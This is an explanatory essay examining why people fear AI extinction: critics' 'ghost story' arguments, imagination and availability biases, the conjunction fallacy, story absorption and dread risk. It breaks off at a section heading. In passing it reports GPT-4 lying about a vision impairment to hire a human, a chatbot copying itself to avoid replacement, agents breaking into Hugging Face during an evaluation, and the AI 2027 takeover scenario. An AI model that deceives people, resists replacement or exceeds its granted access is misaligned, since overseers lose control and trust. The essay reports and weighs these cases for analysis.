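# Emotional and rhetorical explanations of pessimism about AI

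## What critics say drives fear of AI

Some scientists, company heads and ordinary citizens think that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a disaster close to it. Critics dispute the evidence for that view, and many also suggest reasons why people hold it. These critics say people are afraid because ruin is easy to picture, because fear spreads from person to person, because frightening stories are enjoyable to tell, or because somebody gains when the public is scared. Several of the best-known versions of this critique date from the spring and summer of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The debate was still going in November 2026, when the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, wrote at length about the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

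### What the warnings assert

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published the best-known warning about AI, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was kept short because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might make it easier.

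The sentence is brief and gives no probability, date or account of how the extinction would come about, so people with quite different views could sign it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier did. Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he wrote that catastrophic risk from AI and robots was worth worrying about, but that he expected to see new dangers coming long before they arrived. He added, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements."

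"Existential risk", the usual term in this debate, means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as survival under a tyranny people can never escape. The Center deliberately used "extinction" instead, which nobody could mistake for a warning about the economy. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven for *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that the broader term "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people".

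The reasoning is older than ChatGPT. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who signed the statement, laid it out in a 2017 paper, and Heaven summarizes it in three premises. Humans may build a machine that outsmarts every other intelligence, they may fail to control it, and it may do things they do not want. It follows that people could build something that wipes them out and have no way to stop it. Both the premises and the conclusion concern only what is possible, with no estimate of how likely it is. Vold acknowledged this, writing that because such events have no precedent, arguments about them "must be theoretical in nature".

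Some accounts of AI catastrophe don't involve a superintelligence. Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch, AI researchers at Berkeley, describe several routes to disaster, including automated industries that pursue harmful economic goals of their own and states that build superweapons with AI. Hendrycks worries more about a broken system than an all-powerful one. Still, machines that act for themselves dominate the literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the background assumptions of writing on AI existential risk and found that it centres on a power-seeking intelligence that takes control of critical infrastructure or all of humanity.

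In debates about AI, "p(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, and people differ enormously over what counts as a high figure. One contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk has taken place, wrote a post titled *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* and called a p(doom) of 2 to 20% "very low", though in most other settings even a 2% chance of everyone's death would be an emergency.

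"Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe for humanity, but people use it loosely. *Can Humanity Survive AI* uses both "doomers" and "AI safety advocates" for the whole "loose-knit group" that worries about existential risk, whose most prominent researchers are Hinton and Bengio. That group can include both someone who puts the odds of catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts them at 95%, so an explanation of what "doomers" believe may fit one but not the other.

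### The ghost-story critique

Heaven wrote the article for MIT Technology Review in June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, to find out why a view that had recently seemed extreme now had the attention of world leaders. One answer came from Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, the organisation behind the private messaging app, and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the policy implications of AI. She said there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" that AI would pose existential risks. The critique takes its name from another of her remarks: "Ghost stories are contagious—it's really exciting and stimulating to be afraid."

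Whittaker also compared the belief to "an article of faith", with something mythological and almost religious in it. She suggested that it took hold because people associate conversation with other people, so once a program could converse, it became easier to suppose that it could do all sorts of other things, and talk of existential risk followed. She called this "extrapolating without evidence".

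Whittaker first denies that there is evidence and then uses the excitement of fear to explain why people believe anyway. In the line about ghost stories, she assumes that the evidence is missing rather than showing it. Melissa Heikkilä (2023) quoted that line in the magazine's newsletter of 19 June, which had the same title as the article, but left out the sentence about 1950, and so repeated the explanation without the premise it depends on. That premise was also a claim about June 2023, and the evidence about AI can change from year to year, presumably without any change in how much people enjoy ghost stories.

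Heikkilä also reported an objection from Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta. Pineau pointed out that a rational discussion of risk usually multiplies the probability of an outcome by the harm it would do, and said that people who worry about extinction have in effect made the harm infinite. If so, any p(doom) above zero gives an infinite product, which outweighs every finite harm. The objection works against anyone who does reason this way. It has less force against the statement of May 2023, which lists extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that governments address with finite budgets.

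Not everyone Heaven interviewed attributed the new alarm to the appeal of being frightened. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave two explanations: existential risk "has always been a good story", and people had taken a sudden jump in AI's abilities as a sign of more jumps to come. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI lab, had told an audience in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2023, at least partly in response to events, Ng was "keeping an open mind". He said the speed of development had led scientists to rethink the risks, though he still struggled to see how AI could lead to extinction.

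Whittaker's image recurs in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), which describes people repeating alarming accounts of AI "like ghost stories around a campfire" and checks some of the stories. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told one of them to television audiences. In a test, OpenAI's model GPT-4 got stuck on a captcha, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It hired a human through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker grew suspicious. Harari left out that the researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track of the task. But he had not made anything up. OpenAI's published account omitted the same details, and the model did produce the lie about its eyesight.

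Hinton told the other story in a lecture in London in July 2025. He described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, and he concluded that it did not want anyone to shut it down. Quanta Magazine countered with transcripts of a test by Apollo Research, in which researchers had instructed the model to achieve its goal "at all cost". Hinton replied that his source was a paragraph in a different document, the safety documentation for Anthropic's Claude 4. He also argued, independently of the anecdote, that an agent able to set its own subgoals will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks this misdescribes intelligence. She said that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee does not start accumulating all the resources in the world.

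These cases are decent evidence that people retelling a story are more likely to keep the frightening part than the dull conditions around it. They are much weaker evidence about whether the prediction itself is right. Hinton and Mitchell disagree about how a capable agent with a goal would behave, and they would still disagree if the TaskRabbit story were corrected.

### Four claims that critics run together

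Whittaker's line about ghost stories already holds two claims, that fear is catching and that it is enjoyable. Other critics add two more, and people often move between all four as if they were one:

- Destructive futures come to mind more easily than creative ones, so a person who thinks about AI for long enough drifts towards disaster.
- People catch fear of AI from others who express it, whether or not they learn any facts from them.
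- Being afraid is exciting, so people seek out stories of extinction and pass them on regardless of their truth.
- Some people gain money, standing or favourable laws by spreading fear.

The claim about imagination is common in arguments over AI, and Whittaker did not make it. The closest named source is the economist Tyler Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), an essay first published on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen wrote that because it is "easier to destroy than create", people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they talk, and that the case for destruction is "so much more readily articulable". His point is about what is easy to argue, which is close to what is easy to picture but not quite the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a line-by-line *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, denied that worried people reason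 this way at all.

Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, that every important new technology has set off a moral panic (a surge of public alarm out of proportion to the threat), which he described as "a social contagion". Other critics pointed to profit. Michael Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can double as advertising for the technology's power. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

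Any of the four claims can be true while the others are false. An isolated person, with nobody to catch fear from, could still find disaster the easiest outcome to imagine. Fear can spread through a group that takes no pleasure in it. A company can profit from an accurate warning, as smoke alarm makers do when they warn about fires. The claims are also about different people. A profit motive may explain why an executive issues a warning, but not why anyone believes it.

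### How widespread the worry is

Pessimism about AI is common in the United States. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say too quickly. People may give that answer because they are worried about jobs rather than extinction.

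A Quinnipiac poll the same month included a more direct question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The economist Max Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, adds the two and concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is probably too strong, because the question itself brings up the threat and is about what "could potentially" happen. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred might well be somewhat concerned. Roser's broader finding is better supported. In each of five differently worded surveys, all based on random samples, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively.

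In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52% since. ChatGPT and the extinction warnings were both reaching a mass audience around the time of the jump, so the trend alone doesn't show whether people were reacting to the technology or to the warnings.

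Attitudes toward AI differ between countries. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans call AI's present effect on society negative and 10% call it positive, while most of the rest see a mixture. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Matthew Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West". A psychological tendency shared by all people, such as finding destruction easier to imagine than creation, cannot by itself explain why some countries are more afraid than others. Local factors must also play a part, perhaps the news people read or their experience with the technology.

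Even if some mixture of the four claims fully explained the fear of AI, people who have it would still have a reply. *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that when both sides can tell plausible stories, the way to find out who is right is to look at the arguments. True beliefs also have causes. Children often learn to fear traffic from a parent's alarm before they know anything about accident rates, but traffic is still dangerous. The question is therefore whether explaining a fear can also discredit it and, if so, whether it does in the case of AI.

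## Whether destruction is easier to imagine than creation

Even if Tyler Cowen and others are right that ruin is easier to picture or argue for than progress, that alone doesn't make anyone wrong about AI. Most people can picture a plane crash in some detail and still board the plane. To get from easy pictures to mistaken fear, critics need a longer argument:

1. Destructive futures come to mind more easily than creative ones (the imagination asymmetry).
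2. People judge an outcome more probable when they can easily imagine it.
3. The ease of imagining destruction does not reflect how often destruction happens.

If destruction is easier to imagine than creation, people who judge likelihood by ease of imagining will tend to think catastrophe more likely than it is. Zvi Mowshowitz denied that worried people judge this way. The argument also gives the direction of the error but not its size, so someone with a p(doom) of 20% can't use it to decide whether to move to 15% or to 0.1%.

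### Hopes for oneself, worries for one's country

Psychologists use a "future fluency task" to measure how easily people think of good and bad futures. They give people a few minutes to list everything they are worried about in the future and a few minutes to list everything they are excited about, randomizing which list comes first, and then count the answers. If people list more worries, bad futures were presumably easier to think of.

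Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar (2018), in *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, used a version of this task in studies with 691 participants. Americans tended to think positively about their own future and negatively about their country's. Canadians showed the same pattern, which held for both the near and the distant future.

The finding that people imagine more bad events than good ones in their country's future has held up well. Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, gave 912 Americans and Britons one minute for each list of events. On average, the Americans listed 2.99 negative events and 2.04 positive ones in their country's future, and the Britons listed 2.86 and 1.64. The study did not reproduce the earlier finding of optimism about one's own life. Participants listed 3.08 good events and 3.21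 bad ones in their personal futures, which was not a reliable difference. But the study ran between 26 March and 8 April 2020, as the first Covid lockdowns began, and the answers mentioned the virus or the pandemic at least 950 times. When the researchers repeated it with 101 people in April 2022, personal futures were still roughly balanced and national ones were still gloomy.

The gloom is also hard to shift. Peña and Rajaram, in *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking?*, first had American students read neutral statements about the future, such as one about archaeologists finding an Inca coin. The students then listed 5.60 worries for the country and 3.88 things they were excited about. In later experiments the students read cheerful or grim examples instead, some of which supposedly came from other students. Worries outnumbered excitements by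 about as much as before. (An extra run with neutral examples found no significant gap, so the effect doesn't turn up every time.)

Discussion may matter more than examples. In the conference abstract *Collective Future Thinking*, Li and Szpunar (2020) reported that people generate more worries about their country when they discuss its future with others. This is broadly consistent with Cowen's remark that people grow more pessimistic the longer they talk.

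Opinion polls show a similar split. The Pew Research Center found in December 2025 that 59% of US adults thought the country's best years were behind it and 40% thought they were still to come. Axios' *America approaches 250 with its best days in doubt* (2026) describes the public in Pew's surveys as "personally hopeful" but expecting a more divided country.

These results count against the general claim that ruin is easier to imagine than success. If it were, people should also expect their own futures to be bleak. In ordinary times, people mostly picture their careers and marriages going well, even though these can go wrong in more ways than they can go right. Human extinction would be both a collective disaster and a personal one, since the person imagining it would also die. None of these experiments covered it.

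The wording of the question may also matter. *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* (Yao, Multhaup and Salter, 2025) reviews the earlier studies and notes one American exception, in which Topcu and Hirst asked people to list events in the country's next 50 years, rather than worries and hopes, and found no lean toward positive or negative events. One exception is weak evidence, but people asked for worries may just repeat worries they have heard from others.

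China is a bigger exception. In *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal*, Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026) assigned 226 students at Peking University to imagine events in either their own future or their country's, and to rate the tone of each event from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). For events 10 to 15 years away, the average was 5.36 for the self and 5.67 for the country, a difference too small to be reliable. In a second study, of 220 adults from outside the university, the averages were 5.74 and 5.79. Each participant imagined only one kind of future, which avoided a comparison that might have made them feel they ought to praise the country.

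This measure records how pleasant an imagined event is, while the fluency task records how many events come to mind. The researchers could not rule out self-censorship, but they point to national identity, satisfaction with how the country is going and the upbeat tone of official news as likely reasons for the optimism, all of which vary from place to place. The tendency to imagine a bad national future is common, having appeared in the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Turkey, but it seems to come more from what people hear about their country than from a fixed property of minds.

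The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a different explanation. He argues that people's hopes and fears are about the same size when they think about the next day of their own lives, but that fears outgrow hopes as they consider longer periods and more of society. The more technologies, institutions and social processes people learn about, the more worries they can imagine. Abstract categories make this easier, because people can fear a whole class of things without understanding any of them well. People in the ancient world knew of fewer processes and depended less on one another, so they could imagine fewer large fears. Hanson considers AI close to the extreme case, because it could affect almost everything and a great many people could affect it.

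Hanson's account fits the gap between self and country, but it fits the other results less well. In the fluency studies, worries about the country outnumber excitements even for the coming week, and the Chinese participants became more positive as they looked further ahead, though students at Peking University presumably know about many technologies. Hanson also grants that people could assemble hopes from the same parts, and that the money flowing into AI reflects very large hopes. Some worries are also concrete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

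### How ease turns into probability

The link between imagining and believing has better experimental support. Psychologists call it availability when people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Somebody might estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced friends. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, ran experiments with 877 people and found that this usually works, because common things tend to come to mind more easily. But other things also affect how easily examples come to mind, and they skew the judgment in predictable directions. Americans in the 1970s thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed far more.

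Nobody can remember an example of human extinction, so a related shortcut is more relevant here. The same two psychologists named it the simulation heuristic. People imagine a scenario and judge it by how easily they can picture it happening. The psychologists illustrated this with two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both missed their flights, and both had expected to, but most people expect the second man to be more upset because it is easier to imagine him arriving five minutes sooner than the first man arriving half an hour sooner.

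Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely even when the person learns nothing new. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the imagined outcome as well made no further difference.

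Imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem more plausible, at least if the event is emotional. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, collected lists of familiar people, places and objects from 30 students and combined them at random. For each combination, students had 12.5 seconds to imagine a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounter. A day later they imagined half of the encounters three more times, then rated the plausibility of all of them from 1 to 5. The table compares encounters that students had imagined once that day with those they had imagined four times.

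| Type of encounter | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 (not a reliable change) |

A critic of AI pessimism could use this experiment to argue that somebody who imagines a catastrophe every day for years may come to find it plausible through repetition alone. But pleasant encounters also came to seem more plausible, and the increase was not reliably smaller, so an executive who spends the day imagining cures for cancer would be open to the same effect. The unpleasant encounters seemed the least plausible at first, and after four rounds they had only caught up with the others. The experiment therefore supports the link between imagining and believing, but a bias towards doom would have to come from somewhere else, such as a habit of imagining doom more often.

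It's also unclear how much of people's real outlook this link accounts for. Yamashiro's team compared people's lists with their stated feelings about the nation. Those with a larger share of positive events on their future lists were more hopeful, with a correlation of 0.33. Squaring that gives about 0.11, so differences in the lists went along with roughly a tenth of the variation in hope. The correlation with worry was weaker, at −0.20.

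Thinking about an event more does not always make it seem more likely. Psychologists asked one group of people to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive, and another group to recall twelve when they had been unassertive. The first group rated themselves as less assertive than the second. People seem to have taken the difficulty of finding twelve assertive examples as a sign that they were not assertive. Similarly, someone who has to list twelve ways AI could kill everyone might run out of ideas after four and come away reassured.

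In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested how the difficulty of imagining a disease affects people's judgment of their risk of catching it. They invented a disease and told students that it was spreading on campus. In one version it caused muscle aches, headaches and low energy, which are easy to imagine. In the other it caused an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation, which are harder to imagine. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who imagined having the easy version thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine the hard version thought they were less likely to.

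Judging disasters by how easily they can be pictured leads people to exaggerate some risks and underestimate others. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a 2008 book chapter on how biases affect judgments of global risks. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Nobody remembers an extinction, so a person who relies on memory will rate the risk too low.

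People can also fail to imagine destruction, as happened with the atomic bomb. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the US president's chief of staff, said "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks Leahy's doubt was reasonable given what he knew, though people usually tell the story to mock him. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. To anyone who doesn't know about nuclear chain reactions, it sounds absurd that two inert lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way.

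AI catastrophes include both sorts. Decades of films have made an army of killer robots very easy to picture, so people probably do overrate it relative to duller routes to disaster. A system much cleverer than any human is another matter. As Nielsen points out, any route to extinction that people can now describe in detail is one that did not take superhuman intelligence to find. The routes that only such a system could find are, by definition, ones that nobody can picture. A sceptic who asks for a concrete story and hears only vague ones will tend to lower the estimate, whether or not the danger is real. (This doesn't show that the hidden routes exist, of course. "You can't imagine it" is equally true of dangers that aren't there.)

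### Whether destroying things really is easier

The argument also depends on the ease of imagining destruction being misleading. An obvious reply is that destruction is easy to imagine because it is easy to cause. Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders, only one of which is alphabetical. A toddler who pulls down alphabetized books and puts them back at random will almost certainly ruin the order, and is very unlikely to restore it the same way. Most complicated things that people value also have far more broken arrangements than working ones.

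The same goes for anything that needs many parts to work at once. Suppose a machine has 20 essential parts, and each works 99% of the time, independently of the others. The machine then works only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If the future of civilisation depends on a long list of things going right, somebody who finds failure easy to imagine is noticing a real feature of the world. This would be one of the many cases in which the availability heuristic gives the right answer.

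But having many ways to fail doesn't by itself make failure likely. The 3,628,800 orders of the books would be equally likely only if somebody shuffled them, and library shelves mostly stay in order because librarians keep putting books back. Builders choose the rare arrangements that work and repair them when they break. If an engineer gives each part of the machine a backup that also works 99% of the time, a function fails only when both units fail, which happens once in 10,000 times. The whole machine then works 0.9999²⁰ of the time, or about 99.8%. The backups double the number of parts that can break but reduce the chance of a breakdown from about 18% to 0.2%.

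That calculation assumes that the backup does not fail for the same reason as the part it protects. A flood that damages both units, for example, makes the backup useless. AI worries people partly because it might cause this kind of shared failure, for instance if thousands of copies of one system had the same flaw. Repair also requires survivors. Engineers made flying safe largely by studying crashes, but nobody could study human extinction afterwards. Selection and repair are therefore a good answer to fears of accidents and recessions, but a weaker answer to fears of a disaster that people would not survive.

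The counting argument works less well for human extinction, though. A vase is easy to break, but humanity consists of billions of people spread over every inhabited continent, and the loss of any one of them leaves the rest. To kill *everyone*, an attacker would need a great many things to go right, so extinction is the rare arrangement on this way of counting. Destruction is plainly easier than creation for vases, power grids and reputations, but whether that holds for the human species depends on what tools the destroyer has.

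Nielsen's essay is about those tools. As people understand the world better, individuals and small groups gain more power to improve or damage it. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, and his attacks were horrific but did not threaten humanity. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks such weapons would be far easier to develop today. The danger would become extreme if somebody discovered what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap procedure, such as one for making a pandemic virus, that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity.

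No such recipe is known. Nielsen expects people to find one eventually if science continues under its present institutions, and expects a superintelligent AI to speed up the search, though the essay does not fully argue for this. Nielsen suspects that people's views on the matter come largely from their training: physicists and chemists have a feel for how much potential is hidden in matter that many economists lack, but physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. If so, some of the sceptics' confidence could come from a lack of imagination, as some of the fear could come from an excess of it.

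Nielsen notes that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings, including the defences in place. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and a missile shield is worth much more if it comes before the missiles. Nielsen agrees with the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that humanity had come through similar tests before, and says that without the prospect of superintelligence these problems could probably wait for future generations. The worry is that AI could make new dangers appear faster than people can build protections, in which case past success in repairing problems would be a poor guide to the future.

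The difficulty of causing destruction, and how that difficulty is changing, is a better ground for pessimism than the number of ways to fail. Researchers can study both without asking how vivid a disaster feels. This shifts the dispute from psychology to questions such as how hard it is to make a virus or secure a computer network.

### Jobs that nobody can name yet

Employment is the clearest case in which people are misled because they find losses easier to imagine than gains. Most people can name jobs that AI might eliminate, such as translator, paralegal and call-centre worker, but struggle to name jobs it might create, because most of those do not have names yet.

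The economist David Autor and colleagues compared the job titles in US census records over time and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that the census had not listed in 1940. A worried person in 1940 could have predicted the decline of lift operators but hardly the rise of web developers, so a forecast that counted only the jobs people could name would have been far too gloomy.

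The same research gives pessimists some support. Autor's team found that automation reduced the demand for workers more strongly in the past four decades than before, while the boost to demand from inventions that add to what workers can do did not grow to match. New kinds of work also took most of a lifetime to reach that 60%, which was too slow to help someone who lost a job at 55. Earlier machines left most new tasks to people, but if AI can learn a new occupation as soon as it appears, that occupation may employ few people.

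A scenario from February 2026 shows how lopsided such forecasts can be. Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published a fictional memo dated June 2028 in which companies replace office workers with AI, the workers cut their spending, and the companies respond to weaker sales by automating even more. Unemployment passes 10%. The firm presented this as a scenario rather than a prediction. Each step follows naturally from the one before, and the victims are recognisable people with mortgages.

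Critics answered with effects that are harder to picture. The trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that advertised vacancies for software engineers were rising, and argued that when technology makes things cheaper, people spend the savings on something else. "Something else" is hard to make vivid in a story, yet the history of employment since 1940 is largely one of new kinds of work. The reply does not settle what AI will do, since the memo's loop depends on machines also doing the new work, but it does show that the memo would have to establish that new jobs for people will not appear, not merely that nobody can list them.

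The lesson from jobs applies only partly to extinction. People in 1940 could not foresee a great deal of good news. What people cannot foresee about AI could also include good news, in the form of defences nobody has invented, but it could equally include attacks nobody has thought of.

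## How detailed stories make catastrophe seem likely

The claim that AI will cause human extinction is at least as likely as any particular story in which it does. A story in which one company's machine kills everyone in mid-2030 adds a company, a machine and a date to that claim, and any of these could be wrong. Even so, many readers find the story more convincing than the bare claim.

Two of the best-known warnings about AI from 2025 rely heavily on stories. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through a dated timeline until its AIs take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September, and one of its three parts is the story of an AI named Sable.

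### Adding a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a detailed story as more probable than a less detailed claim that it entails. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiments in 1983. In July 1982, they tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome requires the first plus an invasion, but the typical estimate for it was more than three times as high.

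The same thing happened with a forecast about oil, and with one about floods that the psychologists gave to 245 Canadian students. The figures are geometric means, a kind of average less sensitive to extreme answers than the ordinary mean.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
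| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Each person saw only one version of a forecast. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about these experiments, that nobody could therefore have taken the short version to mean "a suspension without an invasion".

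Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman who had been convicted of smuggling and was under police investigation, and asked 171 students to rank what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee *to stop him talking to the police*, 50% did. The psychologists found that a motive has the most effect when it is plausible but would not have come to mind unprompted. Stories about AI often supply such a motive, since most people can't immediately think of a reason why a computer would kill someone.

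These experiments show that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which estimate is wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start to answer an easier question, how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded, and that this answer raises their estimate. Someone who becomes more worried after reading a scenario about AI could have corrected a failure of imagination or been misled by a good story.

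People make this mistake less often when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Of the students, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because everyone in the second group is also in the first. That share fell to 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly picture 100 futures in which AI keeps improving and estimate how many include the story's particular theft, vote and virus.

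Yudkowsky taught people about the conjunction fallacy long before his book with Soares. In *Burdensome Details*, he challenged an imaginary futurist whose forecast involved China and an arms race: "Where did that specific detail come from?" An arms race with China is also central to the plot of *AI 2027*.

### Getting lost in a story

People also question a story less than an argument. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied "transportation", the state of being so absorbed in a story that attention, imagery and feelings all focus on its events. Students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death, then rated their agreement with 15 statements about the experience, such as one about having a vivid image of the girl. The more absorbed they were, the more their beliefs fitted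 the story, for instance about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. More absorbed students also noticed fewer things in the text that seemed false.

It generally made no difference whether the researchers labelled the story as fact or fiction. Green and Brock also cite earlier work in which readers picked up false claims from fiction, including that mental illness is contagious. If AI stories work the same way, labelling them as only scenarios will do little to limit their effect.

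In most of these experiments the researchers only measured absorption, so people who already held the beliefs may have enjoyed the story more. In the last one, they gave some of the 258 participants reading instructions designed to keep them from becoming absorbed. Those readers' beliefs matched the story less, which is better evidence that absorption itself persuades. The change may not last. In a later review, Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily".

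Green and Brock suggest that readers following a plot have less attention left for objections, and that the events start to feel like something they have lived through. Realism may matter too. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read a story about a gay man at a fraternity reunion. Those who were more absorbed found it more realistic, though the correlation doesn't show whether the absorption or the sense of realism came first.

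Bareis and colleagues, who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI risk, criticize the use of what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls "if and then" scenarios. A writer asks readers to suppose that a machine has become uncontrollable, then discusses what should be done about it. People end up debating the response and forget that nobody established the premise.

### Dread

Some hazards frighten people far more than their death tolls would predict. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they seemed. People were most frightened of hazards that felt uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, a combination Slovic called dread risk. How new, invisible and poorly understood a hazard seemed also mattered. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies,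 college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest. Experts ranked it twentieth and motor vehicles first, and their rankings followed annual deaths much more closely.

An AI that kills everyone has nearly every quality on Slovic's lists. *AI 2027* describes an AI that releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines. The victims haven't chosen the risk, can't see it and can't do anything about it. These qualities make the outcome harder to think about calmly without making it more probable.

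Dread can have reasonable grounds, though. Slovic argued that the public cares about things a death count omits, such as whether a hazard could kill many people at once and whether those exposed to it had agreed to it. Annual deaths also cannot measure the risk of extinction, because the count would stay at zero until it was too late.

### Dates and numbers in *AI 2027*

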